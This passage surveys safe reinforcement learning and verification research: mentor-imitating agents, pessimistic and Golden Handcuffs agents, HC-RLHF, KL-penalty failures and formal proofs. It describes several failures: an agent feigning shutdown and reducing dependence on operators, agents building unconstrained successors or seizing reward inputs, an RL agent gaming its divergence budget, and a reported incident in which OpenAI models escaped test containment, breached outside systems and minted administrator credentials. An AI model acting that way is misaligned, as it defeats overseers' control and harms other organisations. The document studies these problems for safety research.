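Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. For example, if the mentor carries soup slowly across a damp floor, doing the same on a slightly wetter floor should be almost as safe as what the mentor would do there.

The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' later paper, which introduced the "Heaven or Hell" problem, works as follows at each step:

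1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If this state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the predicted action.

The agent also asks at random on about $k$ of the $T$ steps, so that its predictions keep improving.

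A wrong prediction does little harm, because the mentor took the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away. Each mistake therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. If a state consists of $n$ numbers, Plaut and colleagues choose

$$\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}, \qquad k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the predictor makes about $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes. The total extra risk is then about

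$$L \cdot T^{-1/(n+1)} \cdot T^{1/(2n+2)} = L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

which tends to zero. The number of requests grows in proportion to $k$, if the states stay within a bounded region. This is slower than $T$, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that stands in a corner all day never drops a pan, but it does nothing useful either. So it may seem surprising that Plaut and colleagues can turn the safety guarantee into a guarantee about reward without changing the algorithm. If the total extra risk is at most $\rho(T)$ in every environment that meets their assumptions, then the agent's expected reward over $T$ steps falls short of the mentor's by at most

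$$(T+1)\,\rho(T).$$

This needs local generalization for the environment's transitions and, in this simple form, for the reward. Standing in the corner does not satisfy the condition, because in some environments the corner is the dangerous place and a mentor would leave it.

The proof relies on the agent never observing the risk. The agent's behaviour therefore cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the same run meets the bound for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions chosen after the run is over.

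The argument connecting this to reward starts with a step $t$ and a set of states, such as those in which the soup has reached the table. Each earlier action's score is the probability of being in that set at step $t$ if the robot takes the action and the mentor takes over afterwards. Whenever the robot's action scores lower than the mentor's would, the robot loses some of this probability. In expectation, these losses add up to exactly the difference between the mentor's and the robot's chances of being in the set at step $t$. The safety bound applies to these scores too, so the difference is at most $\rho(T)$.

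So at every step, the robot is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any set of good states. Over $T$ steps, being in worse states can reduce its reward by at most $T\rho(T)$, and choosing worse actions in those states can reduce it by at most another $\rho(T)$.

The comparison is stricter than the one used for Mentee. It runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its prospects at the first step is penalized for it at every later step.

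The resulting regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is only slightly slower than $T$ when $n$ is large. The table shows how many steps it takes for the average regret per step to fall to 0.1, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Regret | Steps needed | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^4$ | Under 3 hours |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | $10^6$ | 12 days |
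| 5 | $T^{11/12}$ | $10^{12}$ | 32,000 years |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | $10^{22}$ | 300 trillion years |

The agent needs an example from the mentor near every situation it might meet, and the number of examples grows exponentially with $n$. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this number considerably. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it must measure the distance between situations perfectly, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

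For these learners, a second safety property requires no new proof and possibly no new training. If the mentor never causes any of ten harms, the chance that the agent causes at least one is at most ten times the bound for a single harm. But the distance between states must account for every feature relevant to any of the harms. Suppose a rule about collisions depends only on five numbers that describe the robot's position and movement, but a rule about noise also depends on whether the baby is asleep. Adding a sixth number to record this raises the number of steps needed from $10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$.

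### Learning from a safe but mediocre advisor

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor takes an hour to lay the table, the robot may too. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the agent with the best possible policy. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking a best action in every state. An advisor who picks at random among the safe actions meets both conditions.

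The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a model of the environment with a model of the advisor. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise it delegates the decision, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

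With discount factor $\gamma$, the regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, so that $1-\gamma = 0.0001$, these expressions give a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations. But both bounds also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses, which is 1,000 when $N = 100$. With that factor included, the agent would have to look about $10^{16}$ steps ahead to bring the average regret down to 0.1.

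Kosoy's bounds don't depend exponentially on $n$, but her method works only for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the agent never takes an action that the advisor would never take in the same state. If the advisor never carries a hot pan past a child, neither does the robot, even if the reward doesn't penalize it. But the agent checks only whether the advisor might take an action, not how often, so if the advisor runs in the hall once a year, the robot is allowed to run there every day.

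### Avoiding what has never happened before

In a large environment, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it cannot compare its choice with the mentor's in that state. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is instead designed to be wary of new kinds of events. It keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models. It defers to the mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when a randomly chosen model suggests that the mentor could do much better.

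For any event $E$ that a program can detect quickly enough, such as "the robot opens the front door at night", there is a world $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until $E$ happens, all the evidence fits both worlds equally well, so the ratio $c_E$ of their probabilities stays constant. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its models. The worst case for opening the door at night is then zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

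Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent's own choice is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the true world at the start. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, keeping this risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise $w(\mu)$ before the agent begins to act on its own.

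The designer never has to name $E$. The guarantee can fail only if the agent's belief in the true world falls too low, and this condition is the same for every event. The bound therefore covers all events with $c_E$ above a given size at once, and the risk of failure does not add up across events.

Pessimism may also discourage tampering with rewards. Suppose an operator types the robot's reward on a keyboard. The robot's experience fits two hypotheses, that the reward is whatever someone types and that it is how satisfied the operator feels. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would not, because seizing the keyboard could earn it little reward in the worst case.

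Some properties of the mentor's behavior do not carry over to the agent. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually become 99% sure that they do not, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

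This is consistent with the theorem, even though "the observer becomes 99% sure" is also an event that has never happened, because the theorem only makes it unlikely that the agent takes the final step. The agent can bring the observer to 98.9%, and the mentor's next ordinary toss can bring the observer to 99%. A designer therefore has to trust the mentor in situations that the agent has created, as well as in those the mentor would normally get into. For the same reason, a bank whose mentor approves two groups at equal rates cannot count on the agent to do the same.

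### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler agent with a stronger guarantee. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore believes that it has little to gain from trying something new and could lose an enormous amount.

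The agent's beliefs cover every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its initial weight. At each step, the agent calculates the expected value of its best plan. If that value is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the next action. A randomly chosen mentor also takes over from time to time so that the agent can learn from it. The rest of the time, the agent follows its own plan.

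Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check, from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, whether event $E$ has just happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the agent's own policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. For the door at night, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any world the robot considers possible and add a twist: once someone opens the door at night, every reward is $-L$ forever. Describing the twist takes about $K(E)$ extra bits. When the door first opens at night, worlds with this twist therefore hold at least a share $p = 2^{-K(E)-c}$ of the robot's beliefs, for some constant $c$.
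2. Experience cannot reduce this share beforehand, because the twist changes nothing until the door opens.
3. If the robot opens the door, it expects to lose everything with probability at least $p$. In all other cases it can earn at most 1, so the value of opening the door is at most $1-(L+1)p$. This is $-1$ or less if $L+1 \ge 2/p$.
4. The robot follows its own plan only if that plan is worth more than $-1$. The plan therefore cannot begin with opening the door.

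This argument holds whether or not the event is harmful, and whether or not anyone has thought of it. A single value of $L$ covers every event whose description is short enough, with certainty, so there are no error probabilities to add up. If "never open the door at night" and "never run the tap in an empty house" both have short enough descriptions, adding the second rule doesn't require a larger $L$. $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the longest description, whereas in Nayebi's ranked objectives, each further objective roughly doubled the weights above it.

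Once a mentor has opened the door at night, the robot's caution fades gradually. If the robot's own policy causes the $n$th occurrence, then

$$n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2 > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the robot's policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

The guarantee covers only never-properties, since a program must be able to detect the event from a finite record, and it concerns only the action that completes the event. Suppose a robot lets go of a plate, and the plate breaks a moment later. The event "a plate has just broken" shows only in the robot's next observation, so the robot hands over to a mentor after the plate has broken. The guarantee could prevent this only if a short program could recognise letting go in a dangerous place. The prospect of losing $L$ can still deter the robot if it expects the plate to break. If it expects only a 1% chance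 of breakage, $L$ has to be about 100 times larger to have the same effect.

### What the handcuffs cost

The penalty grows exponentially with $K(E)+C$. If this sum is 20 bits, $L$ must be about a million, and if it is 100 bits, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program that recognises a front door in camera images could easily take thousands of bits, unless the robot's observations already include a signal for the door.

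A larger $L$ also makes the agent hand over control more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which low value triggers a handover is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

This number does not grow with time, so the share of such steps tends to zero. But it is about 70 billion when $L$ is a million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe.

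The regular periods of learning from mentors take time as well. At step $t$, a mentor takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays in control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, after a million steps, each period lasts 230 steps and the agent acts on its own for only about 100 steps between periods, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. After a trillion steps, they are in control about 4% of the time.

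In return, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. The number of exceptions among the first $T$ steps grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Cohen and Hutter's agent also catches up with its mentor, but how quickly is not known. Its safety bound gets worse as the true environment becomes more complex. Like Mentee's guarantee, both results compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation.

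The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If no mentor has ever cured a certain disease, and a short program could recognise the decisive step, the theorem implies that the agent will not take that step by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can formally verify their safety.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent would have to consider every program. Cohen and Hutter's version can be restricted to worlds and events that a program can compute within a set time, but it is still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their agent, since these networks also tend toward simple explanations. They report no experiments, and the proof would not cover an approximation.

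The guarantee also depends on the mentors. If a mentor opens the door at night by mistake, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same later. A mentor who takes over halfway through the robot's plan may have no safe action left.

When the robot makes its own plans, it ignores the possibility that a mentor will take over, much as Q-learning ignores interruptions, so it has no direct incentive to prevent a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that this kind of planning can go wrong in an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent plans as if the button did nothing, but learns that its operators scrap any machine whose button fails, it may pretend to be off when someone presses the button and look for ways to depend less on its operators. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its own low expectations trigger the handover, and the mentor can then shut it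 down.

Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop even after taking control of the original agent. The theorem would keep the agent from being the first to do this only if a short program could recognise every way of building a successor.

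## Reinforcement learning of language models

A household robot's sensors can detect that someone has opened the front door, so a designer can write a rule about that event. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A rule such as "never help a poisoner" would need a definition of "help" that covers every possible text, and in many cases people disagree about what counts as help.

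There are also far too many states for a shield. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{1153}$ texts of 256 tokens, but the best shield computations can handle only billions of states. A shield can still enforce simple rules about exact characters. For example, it could block any token that completes the door code 4831, but the chatbot could then write "four eight three one".

### A safety test for human-feedback training

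Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt $x$, and a reward model $r$ learns to score responses so that

$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}.$$

The chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. The whole response usually counts as a single action.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use two models instead of one. The reward model learns from comparisons of helpfulness. A separate cost model $C$ learns from comparisons of harmfulness. Their method, HC-RLHF, then applies a Seldonian test to the average cost:

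1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the chatbot to maximise reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit $\tau$. The pessimism makes the chatbot more likely to pass the final test.
3. The chatbot answers the $n$ test prompts. If $\bar C$ is the average cost of its responses and $s$ their standard deviation, the method releases the chatbot only if

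$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \le \tau.$$

Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". The value $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the second term is about 0.1, so a chatbot passes a limit of 0 if its measured average is about −0.1 or lower.

By the theorem, the probability of releasing a chatbot whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The published algorithm compares the cost with 0 rather than $\tau$, so the proof as written covers only $\tau = 0$. Subtracting $\tau$ from each measured cost fixes this.

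Chittepu and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits average cost but has no final test. For one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 judged the responses:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about eight kinds of harm | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Helpfulness on 100 other prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
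| Harmlessness on the same 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |

In an experiment to check the guarantee itself, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe models in 30 runs on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% limit. But the runs resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

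### What the cost limit leaves open

Like other limits on expected cost, HC-RLHF's limit applies only to the average, so responses with negative costs can offset harmful ones. When Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses still had a cost above the harm threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. The cost model learns only from comparisons, which depend on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. This training therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF adds terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A designer who wants the threshold to reflect harmfulness would need to check it against responses that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

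Fresh test prompts also do not reveal errors in the cost model, because it scores the responses in both training and testing. If it underrates the harm of polite instructions for making poison, the chatbot can learn to write them and still pass. Users can change their prompts after release, for instance by rephrasing a request until it works. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee.

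HC-RLHF has only one cost limit, so a low score for insults can offset a high score for leaking private data. Separate limits would need a cost model for each harm, with its own human comparisons. Each test could still use the same error probability $\delta$, because a chatbot that breaks a limit can be released only if it passes the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The union bound used earlier for Seldonian tests is therefore sufficient but not necessary when release requires passing every test. However, requiring every test makes good chatbots fail more often. A chatbot that passes each of eight independent tests with probability 95% passes all eight only 66% of the time.

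### Why staying close to a trusted model can fail

RLHF usually includes a second safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the model that the developer started with. This base model has learned to imitate text written by people. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\beta$:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\beta(\text{actions})}\right].$$

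If the base policy never does something, a policy with a finite divergence from it never does it either. If an event has probability $p$ under the base policy, making it certain requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats, which is about 14 nats for a one-in-a-million event.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when the base policy only imitates the people the developer trusts. Suppose those people would never delete a customer's records without asking. An imitator that has never seen a similar request lacks the data to rule out deletion, so it might give deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent could then delete the records every time while diverging from the imitator by about 7 nats, although its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

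Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe people's behaviour and weights programs by length, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does. The argument also uses a similar twist:

1. Take any program that describes how the people behave, and add a twist: after some event that has never happened, such as the first message in Welsh, they do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. Suppose describing the twist takes $\Delta$ extra bits.
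2. As before, experience cannot reduce the twisted program's relative weight until the event happens.
3. When the event happens, the imitator gives at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to reward-seeking behaviour. The agent can adopt this behaviour for the rest of its life at a total cost of about $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

Such twists made the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, but here they let an agent stop behaving like the people it is supposed to resemble while incurring only a small penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the description, regardless of how harmful the behaviour is. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

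Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the base policy. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent used most of its budget on the first few turns and needed very little to continue. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

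A total divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a pattern that the base policy produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. Giving the agent longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the silence less frequent. Behaviour can therefore change greatly even when the average divergence per token is small.

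The agent taught badly but did nothing catastrophic. The experiment does not confirm every step of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it shows that an agent can find simple behaviour that people rarely display and repeat it with little penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of its most plausible models of the trusted people and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. For example, if three models assign probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0% to a deletion, the imitator assigns it 0%. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

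If the set is large enough, the true model $\mu$ stays in it forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The pessimistic probability $\nu$ of any action is then never higher than the true one, which gives

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\nu) \ge D(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the people. If the people never delete records without asking, neither does the agent. The same $\delta$ applies to everything else the people never do, so a second property of this kind needs no new proof.

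The guarantee is weaker for things that people do rarely. If people accidentally reveal a password in one conversation out of 10,000, always revealing one requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from their behavior. An agent limited to 10 nats could therefore reveal a password every time, even with a perfect model of people.

The probability of asking for help tends to zero, but the agent may never stop asking. The known bound would allow it to ask with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, which adds up to about 2,000 requests in a million steps. No computer can run the pessimistic imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate it efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might help, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could miss a plausible model.

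### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of approaches to proving that AI systems are safe, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

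The shield for the hot-water tank already had all three parts: a game with 602 states, two rules in LTL, and an algorithm that finds the winning region. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for much more capable systems. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, as operators of critical infrastructure must. They also argue that research could make such guarantees feasible without making these systems much less competitive than others.

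For a chatbot, the world model would have to include the people who read its output. An explanation of how a drug affects the heart may help a nurse or a poisoner, and the text alone may not show which one asked for it. Adding a second safety property could also require extending the world model. For example, a proof about privacy would need a model that includes who owns a photograph, which might be left out of a model used for a proof about physical injury.

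Recent general criticisms of formal verification also apply to this proposal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only the model and specification it was written for. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean different things. A valid proof that a chatbot never writes text a classifier marks as harmful could still offer little protection if the classifier is faulty.

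Another objection is that proofs take too much expert work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI could solve this by writing the proofs. A small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again, so nobody has to trust the AI. This answers the objection, but checking a proof does not show whether the world model is accurate. Asking for high confidence instead of certainty allows for some doubt about the model, but that confidence still needs evidence from outside the proof.

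### Proofs about the surrounding software

The programs around a language model are easier to specify than its answers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

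The proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which passes an input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They cover every input under 64 MB, rather than only the many inputs that ordinary testing tries. The result holds within a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

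*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for the more widely used x86 processors. The proof covers everything a Linux process does while running one complete program. Like Claude's proofs, it applies to the compiled code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

Such proofs could protect the software used to contain an AI agent. Because they cover all permitted inputs, they would hold regardless of what text the agent sent or how its policy changed during training. But each proof covers only the property it was written for. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong date, or leak secrets by taking longer to process some than others. Proving that neither happens would require new specifications and, for the timing leak, a comparison between runs.

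### A test environment that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The models broke into real computer systems, including OpenAI's own, and the incident also involved a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete the tests.

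The tests lacked containment, the property that nothing the models do can affect a computer outside the test environment. This is a never-property, and the environment had controls meant to enforce it, but they did not withstand everything the models could do. A cost limit like the one in HC-RLHF would not have ensured containment, because it applies when a developer decides whether to release a model, and these models were acting during internal tests.

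Proofs that the surrounding software cannot crash would have covered only part of the problem. Axios reports that in a separate test run, another OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Software that accepts a valid key may be working as specified. To rule out such an incident, a designer would have to prove that no agent can obtain such a key, using a world model that includes what earlier agents leave behind.

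OpenAI's investigation of the incident found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment and exploit parts of it. OpenAI plans to strengthen network protections and confinement, change reinforcement learning, and monitor the models' written reasoning more closely. Proven containment could keep such an agent inside its test environment, but the agent could still have the same habits when a developer later gives it access to the internet.
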